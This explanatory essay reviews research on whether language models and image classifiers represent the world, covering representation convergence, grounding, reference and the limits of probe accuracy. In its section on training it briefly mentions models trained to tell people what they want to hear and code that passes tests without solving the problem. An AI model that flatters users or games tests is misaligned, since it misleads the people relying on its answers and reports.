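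Some recent mathematics supports this. The vectors that language models learn for the twelve months form a circle, with December next to January. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives such patterns from word counts. The circle follows if the chance of two months' names appearing near each other depends only on how many months apart they are. The pattern persists even when the counts change substantially, because many other words help to produce it. The same theory predicts how well a linear probe should recover coordinates, the kind of result Gurnee and Tegmark reported. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves a more general version that also covers musical chords, whose vectors form the circle of fifths.

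The months are a realistic example of the four-cities puzzle. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle can be matched to the twelve months in 24 ways that preserve every distance, because January can be at any point and the months can run in either direction. The shape alone therefore does not determine which point represents January.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns published analyses using static word embeddings as a control in place of a language model's activations. Static embeddings give every word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Whatever a probe can recover from these vectors was already present in the relations among words, so recovering it from a large model is poor evidence of anything beyond those relations.

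None of this proves that language models represent only facts about words. People write about turquoise and navy as they do partly because of how the colours look, so the vectors can match both the word statistics and the colours. What they represent depends on which match explains the model's success. Williams suggests looking at cases where the word statistics differ from the facts. For example, text probably mentions Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital. Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to fit the real capitals better, then adjust them to fit the word statistics better, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

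None of the studies Williams reviews does quite this. Chen and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they moved the activations for city names toward or away from the positions a probe associated with the true coordinates. Moving them away made the models clearly worse at naming a city's country, and moving them closer helped a little. But the team did not try the same with word statistics, so the experiment did not compare the two explanations. Work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick bears on the other requirement, that processing respond to relations. They extracted the vector that a model added in going from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and adding it elsewhere often moved the model from another country to its capital, though in 37% of cases it had no effect.

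The same difficulty arises for image classifiers. Suppose the animal classifier places photographs of horses near those of donkeys and far from those of cows, but puts the photograph of the farmer's cow at night among the horses. That photograph is in the wrong place if the distances stand for how closely the animals are related, but in the right place if they stand for how similar the photographs look. Both interpretations fit the daylight photographs well, so the disjunction problem arises again for whole patterns of states.

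### Do large models converge on one picture of reality?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares models with one another rather than with the world. It claims that as neural networks improve, their internal geometries grow more alike, even when some learn from images and others from text, and that all are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things.

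Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the language model, then calculated the fraction that the two lists shared. Better language models scored higher. The highest scores were around 0.16 out of 1, which means that the lists shared 1.6 neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

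They also explain why models might converge. Certain networks learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In an idealised world, such a network ends up with vectors whose similarity, apart from a constant, is

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. The value is high if two things occur together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and that no two events share either. Images then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a network that sees and one that reads arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found roughly this for colours, whose familiar layout emerged both from text and from how often colours occur together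 in photographs.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that its argument depends heavily on the assumption that images and text each correspond one-to-one with underlying states of the world. A photograph can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech, and no caption contains everything in a picture. In a small test, though, longer and more detailed captions made the representations in language and vision models more similar.

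Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the measurements would make bigger models look more alike even if they were not. One popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between inputs in one model with all those in another. It gives unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers.

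Their remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture goes with the wrong one, and recompute the score many times. If τ is now the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and s is the real score, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are near which, but not about the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's more down-to-earth student.

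Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may itself have removed the trend. When the score is the best match over many layers, the level to subtract can grow faster with model size than the score does. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85, though the family had only three sizes, so these figures are rough. But when Shi and colleagues compared models at one fixed depth and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues did, the CKA trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall layouts converge. Shared-neighbour scores also need care, because they depend on the size of the set. For typical pairs of vision and language models, the score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 pictures to 16,384, since matching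 the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set is a much finer test.

Models' internal representations can also be similar for reasons other than learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from shared design, shared inputs or the measure itself. Trained models may still converge partly through learning, but a high score alone is hard to interpret.

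Landau and Keren argue that even real and complete convergence would not show what the models represent. The scores compare one set of similarities with another, and they can't distinguish a correct state from a mistaken one or determine which of several possible contents a state has. Models trained on large datasets might simply develop similar useful structures. Huh and colleagues leave open what the "events" in their idealised world are, and allow that an event might be only a label linking observations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

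Landau and Keren seem right about this. If a hundred models arranged four states in the same square, each arrangement would still match the four cities in eight ways, and the additional models would not rule out any of them. They recommend looking instead at which tasks the shared states help each model with and which later parts of the network rely on those states.

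## Whether a system trained on text can represent things beyond text

A camera connects the animal classifier to horses, but many language models have received only text. Suppose researchers find a state in such a model that is active whenever the text is about Paris. The state might represent the city, the word "Paris", or the word's statistics, such as how often it occurs near "France" or "Seine".

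If a state that is active for "Paris" is also active for "the French capital", but not for the Trojan prince called Paris, it doesn't simply represent the word. This is only weak evidence that it represents the city rather than the statistics of text, because "the French capital" and "Paris" occur in similar contexts. Which of the two it represents affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose most writers put a certain museum on the wrong bank of the Seine, and the model's states do the same. The states are wrong if they represent the city, but right if they represent how people write about it. This is another case of the distance problem, in which the chain between the thing and the state also includes people.

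### The octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller think that text-only language models are in the same position.

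They expected the octopus to give itself away eventually, for example if the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version of the story, the islanders might never notice the change. Their version is a better test because we can no longer rely on bad replies to show that the octopus's states are not about coconuts.

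Williams observes that the story is most persuasive if we assume that only causal or informational links can connect a state to something outside it, and that text does not supply the right kind of link. In its strongest form, the premise is that a state can be about coconuts only through direct contact with them, which is too strong. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reply similarly in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing affects a model's activations. They add that a representation need not be an effect of its object. A barometer can represent a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

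These examples show that representing something doesn't require direct contact with it, but they don't establish that the model's state is about Paris. Williams notes that people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. The causal chain from Paris to the model also runs through the word "Paris" and its statistics, and the state could represent any link in that chain.

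Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that the octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, much as scientists infer the existence of things too small to see. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that language models do this. The octopus would have an advantage over a text-only model because it has handled shells and stones and could guess that a coconut is something hard and round. The model would have to learn even what "hard" and "round" mean from text.

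### Words with a history

Another reply starts with words rather than internal states. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic that happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants' pattern is not about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Peano, even though it is false because Gödel proved the result.

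Suppose Luke has heard of Peano only from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever fits the user's beliefs, Luke would be referring to Gödel and the message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in explaining what a name refers to by its history. On this view, Luke refers to Peano because the name reached Luke through a chain of people that leads back to Peano.

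Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have still said something false, because they use "beech" to mean whatever tree experts call a beech.

A language model could learn the name "Peano" from the same article and produce the same false sentence. For Mandelkern and Linzen, whether the model's word refers to Peano depends mainly on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They leave open whether it does, though chatbots' fairly ordinary use of words supports the idea. Belonging might also require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but language models are best at connections between words.

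Intentions are a more serious obstacle. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a speaker's intention is needed to settle which of an expression's many possible meanings applies, and that language models have no such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention may be slight, perhaps only an implicit aim to use a word as others do. Young children refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. It is unclear whether a language model has even this implicit aim.

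Even if a model's words refer to things, its internal states may not represent anything. The word "Paris" on a photocopied page still refers to the city, but nothing inside the photocopier represents Paris. Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences, which is a reason to look inside them for representations, but the history of the words does not guarantee that there are any.

Putnam's Twin Earth example suggests a further difficulty. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. Even before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, "water" referred to one liquid on Earth and another on Twin Earth. If developers on both planets trained identical models on identical text, every activation in one model would match an activation in the other. If the models' states inherited their content from the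 words, the two sets of states would be about different liquids, and no probe or intervention could reveal the difference.

### Meaning as a role among other states

According to conceptual role semantics, a state's meaning lies in its relations to other states, especially in reasoning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022). The idea works well for the word "and". Someone who infers "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet", and infers "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", seems to understand the word fully. A language model could learn these inferences from text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its representation of "and" might then be as meaningful as such a representation can be.

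"Paris" is different because it is supposed to refer to something in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words that need definitions. Twin Earth raises the same problem, since people on both planets draw the same inferences from "water" but refer to different liquids.

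Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples naming the direction of the 1. When the examples covered only northerly and easterly positions, the model could still name southerly and westerly ones. It also adapted when the researchers rotated the grids so that the directions no longer matched the usual ones.

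The model had evidently learned how the directions are related. But those relations fit more than one arrangement, as with the square of four cities, so only the examples could determine which way counted as north. A state's role among other states can explain much of what a model does with "Paris", such as connecting it with "France", without explaining what makes any of those states about a place.

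### What training rewards

Harnad called his puzzle the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version for neural networks the vector grounding problem. They ask how vectors that a network processes only as numbers could refer to things in the world without people interpreting them.

Researchers use "grounding" in several ways, which can make the problem look easier than it is. The term can mean linking a word to sensory representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding or to a database. Each of these links one representation to another without explaining how any of them connects to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore focus on "referential grounding", the link between a representation and the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant sense but argues that the problem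 is still unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution has two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through people and their writing. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets if training kept it for doing so. The second condition is harder to meet, since the immediate task in training is to predict text.

Williams uses an imaginary case to show why the task matters. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most continue to write "Warsaw". A language model that nobody has retrained also answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most probable next word. The answer is the same either way, so we need a reason other than the answer to attribute one task rather than the other.

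Williams looks for that reason in the model's training, following Shea's idea that past feedback determines what counts as success. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, and its loss does not depend on whether the text is true.

Suppose that in the training text, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 60% of the time and with "Canberra", the correct answer, 40% of the time. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of p and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss is

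−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when p is 0.6. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of about 2.77. Pre-training would therefore push a well-informed model towards the common mistake. True answers may be more common than false ones in most texts, but pre-training then favours them because they are common.

Many models then go through fine-tuning with human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer. The training program adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If reviewers reject "Sydney" because Sydney is not the capital of Australia, the model stops giving that answer partly because it is false.

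Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text, and that this kind of fine-tuning can add the task of giving true answers. After Poland moves its capital, the answer "Warsaw" still succeeds at the first task but fails at the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that fine-tuning can give a model's internal states functions that involve the world. They add that a chatbot that often makes things up can still have states about the world, as long as training kept those states because they carry information about it.

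The weak point of this argument is that reviewers compare answers with their own beliefs. If they all thought Sydney was Australia's capital, they would reject "Canberra". The feedback therefore fits "what reviewers accept" at least as well as "what is true", which is another form of the disjunction problem. Defenders can reply that reviewers who check an atlas prefer "Canberra" because it is the capital, so the fact helps explain the feedback. This reply is convincing for capital cities but less so where reviewers guess or prefer a flattering answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models as trained partly "to tell people what they want to hear".

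Jumbly Grindrod raises a different objection. Pre-training accounts for most of what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if such a minor part of training determined whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how good a system's outputs are and whether its states represent anything are separate questions. That seems right, since simple animals can represent things despite their limited abilities, and a network assembled by chance could perform very well without representing anything.

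But Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, holds that fine-tuning mainly controls a model's output and changes its internal representations little. If so, the state for Paris was already there, and fine-tuning at most preserved it. Defenders of the argument would then have to say that preserving a state can give it a new function. They could argue, as with weights that had lucky starting values, that training would have changed the state if it had been harmful.

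The view also implies that two models with identical weights can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to have exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned one. On their view, states that owe their content to fine-tuning represent things in the fine-tuned model but not in the pre-trained one. Anyone who rejected a purely historical theory because of the classifier made by chance will find this hard to accept too.

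### When predicting text might require facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Many sentences can express the same fact, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the fact than by memorising every sentence that expresses it. They expect this mostly in limited domains with strict rules, and their main example is a small model trained on records of moves in the board game Othello.

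Williams also allows that a pre-trained model might represent real places as a step towards predicting text. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it might first work out a country's true capital and then give a different answer. But the statistics of country and city names alone might also be enough. Knowing the task of the whole model therefore doesn't settle what its internal states represent.

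Williams proposes an experiment that adjusts a model's activations to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely. The experiment needs a measure of success that suits the model's training. Chen and colleagues judged their models by whether they named the right country for a city. Williams argues that, because these models had not been fine-tuned with human feedback, the right measure was how probable their answers were as text. For a fine-tuned model, the right measure would be whether the answers were true. The same intervention could therefore support different conclusions about the two kinds of model.

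### Images, robots and tools

Goldstein and Levinstein think that models that also receive images gain a form of sensory grounding that text-only models lack. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more skeptical, because a link between words and image vectors still connects one representation with another.

Their example is CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Training penalises it for wrong matches, and they doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching requires. That may be too strict, because people write captions to describe what pictures show, so a wrong match is often also a mistake about what was in front of the camera. The labels used to train the animal classifier connect it with horses in a similar way.

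In a 2026 blog post about their paper, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in robots such as those that run Google's Gemini Robotics models. These models learn from combinations of images, language, information about the robot's body and records of movements. Training may preserve some of their states because those states help the robot change its surroundings as intended. If a robot reaches for a cup and misses, it has failed, regardless of what people have written about cups. However, if training only compares the robot's movements with recorded ones, the immediate standard is matching the recording, not reaching the cup. Connecting a language model to a robot body that a separate program controls also does not by itself give the model new content.

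When a language model uses tools, it can be unclear whether the model or a larger system does the representing. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model that can search the web might name the new capital the next day, even though its weights had not changed. Together, the model and search engine would track the capital better than the model alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, to a planning component or to the whole loop of actions over time, and suggest that different parts may acquire content in different ways.

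Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The reward then depends on how the code behaves rather than on a reviewer's opinion, so it is harder to argue that the model's states are only about reviewers' opinions. But code can pass the tests without solving the problem, and success at writing code does little to connect a state with Paris.

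Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. A model's training differs greatly from a human life, and the model might group things in whatever way helps it predict text or earn rewards. In that case, the state for Paris might represent something other than the city, the word or the word's statistics.

### A definition of a world model

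AI researchers often discuss these questions by asking whether a network has a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition that keeps the world separate from the data. Let W be the world, X the data and α the process that produces data from the world. For a language model, W includes Paris and the people who write about it, α includes their writing, and X is the resulting text. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations. These contain a world model if a simple formula g, such as a linear probe, can turn them into a simplified description of the world that is correct. In symbols, for any state w of the world,

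g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

where φ₁ is a simple rule that gives the description directly from the world. In practice the two sides only have to match approximately. The formulas must be simple because a complicated enough g could do most of the work itself.

One of their examples is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative. Here the world includes the reviewers and their feelings, and the data are the reviews. The formula g returns the neuron's value, and φ₁ is the judgement of a person who labels the reviewer's feelings.

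Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple formula could extract it from the data directly.
- It is "emergent" only if no such formula could extract it from the network's output. A network trained to report a reviewer's feelings would fail this condition, because the task itself demands the information.
- It is "causal" if it helps to determine some aspect of the output. Radford's team set the neuron to 0 and got negative continuations of a review, then set it to 1 and got positive ones.

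It can be hard to show that a system has learned a world model. Word counts alone contain some geographic information, so Li and colleagues say that more work is needed before the probes for places and dates can count as evidence of a world model.

The definition also implies that good performance alone does not show that a system represents something. A program could predict every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, without having a model of the game in any useful sense. Researchers can then experiment on a network's activations instead of arguing about whether it "understands" a game.

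The definition does not settle whether a state represents the city or the way people write about it. Because W includes the writers, their habits are facts about the world too. The rule φ₁ could pick out Poland's official capital or the city that most writers call the capital. Before the imagined move to Kraków, the same activations satisfy the equation under both rules. Afterwards they satisfy it only under the rule about writers. The state may have represented writers' habits all along, or it may represent the capital and now be wrong.

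## What the accuracy of a probe shows

Under the definition of a world model, a simple formula must recover facts about the world from activations. The formula is usually a probe, and the evidence that it works is its score on new examples. The studies of gorillas, colours and cities also relied on such scores. A good score guarantees that the activations carry some information about the labelled feature, and a short derivation gives the amount, but it is much harder to show that the activations represent the feature.

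### What a good score guarantees

A researcher trains a probe by lowering its loss on some labelled photographs, then tests it on others so that memorising the training photographs doesn't help. One common score is accuracy, the share of test photographs that the probe labels correctly. Another is the average loss, calculated here in bits using base-2 logarithms.

The average loss limits how little information the activations can carry. Let Z be the label and h the activations. Let q(Z|h) be the probability the probe gives to the correct label, and p(Z|h) the probability that this label really has among photographs with those activations. If E stands for the average over all photographs, the expected loss L splits into two parts:

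L = E[−log₂ q(Z|h)]

= E[−log₂ p(Z|h)] + E[log₂ (p(Z|h) / q(Z|h))]

= H(Z|h) + D

As before, H(Z|h) is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the activations. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative. The natural logarithm of a number x is at most x − 1, so for any activations, summing over the possible labels gives

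Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

and the left side, averaged over activations, is −D in different units. The expected loss is therefore at least H(Z|h), which means that

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use this bound to treat probing as a way of estimating mutual information.

Suppose half of the test photographs show horses, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe is right 95% of the time. If it always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95, its average loss is about 0.29 bits, so the activations must carry at least 0.71 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a horse. If it always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.999, the loss on each mistake is much larger. The average loss rises to about 0.50 bits and the guaranteed minimum information falls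 to 0.50 bits, although the accuracy is the same.

A low loss shows that the activations carry information about the property, but a high loss may mean either that they carry little or that the probe is bad at extracting it. Pimentel and colleagues found an example when they estimated how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained given its vector from BERT or from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For English, they estimated 0.23 bits for BERT and 0.39 for fastText. For Turkish, they estimated 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. On their assumptions, the true uncertainty can't be higher for BERT, because its vector determines the word and therefore the fastText vector. The Turkish estimate was higher for BERT because its probe was further from the best possible one.

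### No more than the input already had

A layer computes its activations from the input x, so someone who knows the input learns nothing more from the activations. Since extra knowledge never raises uncertainty on average,

H(Z|x) = H(Z|x,h) ≤ H(Z|h)

and so I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;x). This is the data-processing inequality. No layer of the animal classifier can carry more information about horses than the pixels did.

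Pimentel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about language models. If BERT turns every sentence into a different set of vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so the two carry exactly the same information about grammar. The assumption is mild, because it fails only if two sentences produce exactly the same long lists of numbers. Under this assumption, we don't need a probe to show that BERT's vectors contain information about parts of speech. The same would be true of a BERT with random weights, provided that it still gave different sentences different vectors.

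Suppose a researcher fits a probe to raw pixels and makes it as large as the classifier being studied. The probe will detect horses very accurately because it is now an image classifier itself. Few people would conclude that the pixels represent horses in any demanding sense. A large probe on a middle layer of the classifier might also be doing some of the classification itself, and its accuracy alone doesn't show how much.

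Many researchers respond by using only simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue that to measure information, researchers should instead use the best-performing probe they can find, even if it is complex, because a better probe has a smaller D and gives a tighter bound. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and the information being present. But they accept that we would then learn about language from a perfect probe, and nothing about BERT. They suggest studying how easy the information is to extract, though they admit that nobody had defined ease of extraction precisely enough.

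Ease of extraction changes from layer to layer. A weighted sum of pixels is a poor horse detector, while a weighted sum of activations in a later layer may be a good one. The later layer has no new information, but some of its information is in a more accessible form. Accessibility matters under the standard that a state represents information later stages could use. Barez and colleagues describe one way to measure it, which is to penalise a probe for its complexity as well as its errors.

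Researchers still disagree over weak and strong probes. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi explicitly measure what a particular form of decoder can recover. In nine image classifiers, they tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from its output, then repeated the test with the layer's trained weights replaced by random ones. Larger decoders recovered more where a layer's output had fewer numbers than its input, but in 18 of 20 comparisons, decoder size did not change whether the trained or the random layer allowed better recovery. The difference between a trained and an untrained layer may therefore depend less on the choice of probe than the scores themselves do.

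### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019. They wanted to know how well a probe could do on labels that have nothing to do with language. In their control tasks, each word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "horse" might always belong to category 3. A probe can succeed only by memorising which word goes with which label. The researcher then computes

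selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, while a small one scores 95% and 70%. The large probe has a selectivity of 5 points and the small one 25. The small probe's accuracy on parts of speech is lower, but it is better evidence about the vectors because it is harder to explain by memorization.

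The check works only if every occurrence of a word gets the same random label. If each occurrence had its own, no probe could predict the labels of new occurrences, and every probe would pass.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the memorised label for a familiar word and the most common label for an unfamiliar one. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The control task also lacks the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, since it gives a word like "love" a single random label even though the word can be a noun or a verb.

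These are good reasons not to treat selectivity as a measure of how well a probe reveals grammar. It is still useful for checking whether a probe would have scored well with any labels at all, but it can't distinguish a feature from others correlated with it. A probe that detects green pasture could have high selectivity for "horse", because random labels aren't correlated with pasture.

### The decoder's dictum

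Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with brain scans. A functional MRI scanner measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers show people two kinds of pictures, fit a linear classifier to the pattern across voxels, and test whether it can predict which kind a person is seeing. They call this method decoding, and the classifier is a probe.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that much of this research depends on an inference they call the decoder's dictum: if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

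The dictum has a reasonable motivation. If one brain area uses a code, other areas must be able to read it, so the information has to be recoverable. Neurons plausibly read their inputs through something like a weighted sum, which is also what a linear classifier computes, so the brain could extract whatever the classifier can. Many neuroscientists also hold a view close to Dretske's, that a state represents what it carries information about if the information is in a usable form.

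Ritchie and colleagues accept most of this for the sake of argument but dispute the inference from what a classifier can decode to what the brain represents. A linear classifier is "informationally greedy", meaning it exploits any difference between the two conditions, whether or not the brain does. The primary visual cortex, V1, is a good test because neuroscientists know a lot about it. Classifiers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from V1, and V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum is correct in this case. But the columns of cells that respond to different orientations are about 2 millimetres across or less, which is smaller than a typical voxel. The classifier may be relying on uneven sampling of the columns, on a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or on the edges of the stimulus.

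The dictum ranks brain areas wrongly for motion. Most cells in area MT respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1's cells are sensitive to motion. Yet motion can be decoded more accurately from scans of V1. One study that Ritchie and colleagues cite reported 86% accuracy for V1 and 65% for MT. Failure to decode is also misleading. In part of the macaque brain, single-cell recordings show a strong response to face identity, but a classifier could not recover identity from scans of the same area.

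A probe's accuracy is better evidence that a state guides behaviour if it varies with that behaviour. In one experiment, a classifier could recover the category of a shape from two brain areas, but only one area's results depended on whether the person had answered correctly. That area is the better candidate for guiding the answer. However, a state can correlate with the information behind a decision without being the state that the decision relies on. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees an illusion, perhaps because it affects later processing that determines what the person sees.

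Researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation exactly, whereas a voxel in a brain scan gives only a coarse measurement. But a probe may still use the information in those activations in a way the network doesn't. If a layer has 4,000 activations, training a linear probe fits 4,000 weights to the researcher's labels, and the next layer may combine the same activations quite differently.

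### Choosing the label

The researcher has to supply a probe's label, even if the probe uses exactly the information that the system uses. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who scans people looking at pictures of living and non-living things. A classifier separates the two, and the neuroscientist concludes that the patterns represent "living" and "non-living". The neuroscientist then dies and the notes are lost. A colleague finds the scans, notices that the pictures also divide into small and large things, and fits a classifier for size. This classifier works equally well because every living thing in the set happened to be small.

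The evidence now supports two contents for the same patterns equally well. A third experiment with elephants and teaspoons would separate them, as Gessell and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue that some further category will always fit the new pictures as well. This is an experimental version of the disjunction problem. In practice, it is more a reason to vary the test sets than to give up, since an elephant would rule out "small". Even so, the accuracy that the researcher reports, say 95%, is specific to the chosen label and set of pictures.

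A label can also identify the right subject but the wrong coding scheme. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which the internal code for numbers was binary. Although the code contained no decimal digits, the researchers successfully decoded it using features of the numbers' decimal form, because there is a systematic mapping between the two schemes.

This can happen even with a linear probe. Four binary digits can encode the numbers from 0 to 15, so that 13 is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 0 + 1. A probe that gives these digits weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and uses a threshold of 9.5 will always correctly identify the tens digit of the decimal form, which is 1 for numbers from 10 upwards and 0 for the rest. Yet no part of the code is a tens digit, and a system that used the code could add or compare numbers without ever computing one.

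Both schemes stand for thirteen, so the probe would correctly identify which number a state represents. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the state represents that number, and therefore which changes to the state would turn thirteen into twelve.

### Truth and negation

Some researchers have used sentences labelled true or false to fit probes to detect whether a language model registers a sentence as true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether such probes would still work on sentences containing "not". The probes were more than 80% accurate on the original kind of sentence but between 40% and 60% accurate on negated ones, about what guessing would give.

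The bound on information still holds for the original sentences, whose activations did carry information that separated true from false. But the probes had learned to detect something that correlates with truth only in sentences without a "not". For instance, they might have detected whether the parts of a sentence belong together. "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together both in "Paris is the capital of France", which is true, and in "Paris is not the capital of France", which is false.

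This failure shows that a high score on held-out examples is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth when those examples come from the same narrow source as the ones used for fitting. The model may still have a state for truth, and a probe fitted to both kinds of sentence might find it. That probe would then need a test on another kind of sentence, such as conditionals or reported speech.

### Right answers that the model does not give

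In a study of addition, by contrast, probes did better than the model. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, sums of two three-digit numbers such as 652 + 185. They chose 800 sums so that the model got about half right, and recorded its activations just before it answered. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct answer, using 70% of the sums for training and the rest for testing.

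In the last few layers, the better probes predicted the model's answer about 92% of the time and recovered the correct digit more than 90% of the time. A probe that copied the model's answer would have been right on only about half of the sums, because the model got the rest wrong. Even if the better probes had missed the correct digit only on sums the model got wrong, they would still have recovered it for at least 80% of those sums.

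The probe's accuracy depended heavily on its form. A probe that decoded the digit as a position along a straight line did badly in every layer. One that decoded it as an angle around a circle did well, as did two more flexible probes. Anyone who had tried only the straight-line probe might have concluded that the digit wasn't in any layer.

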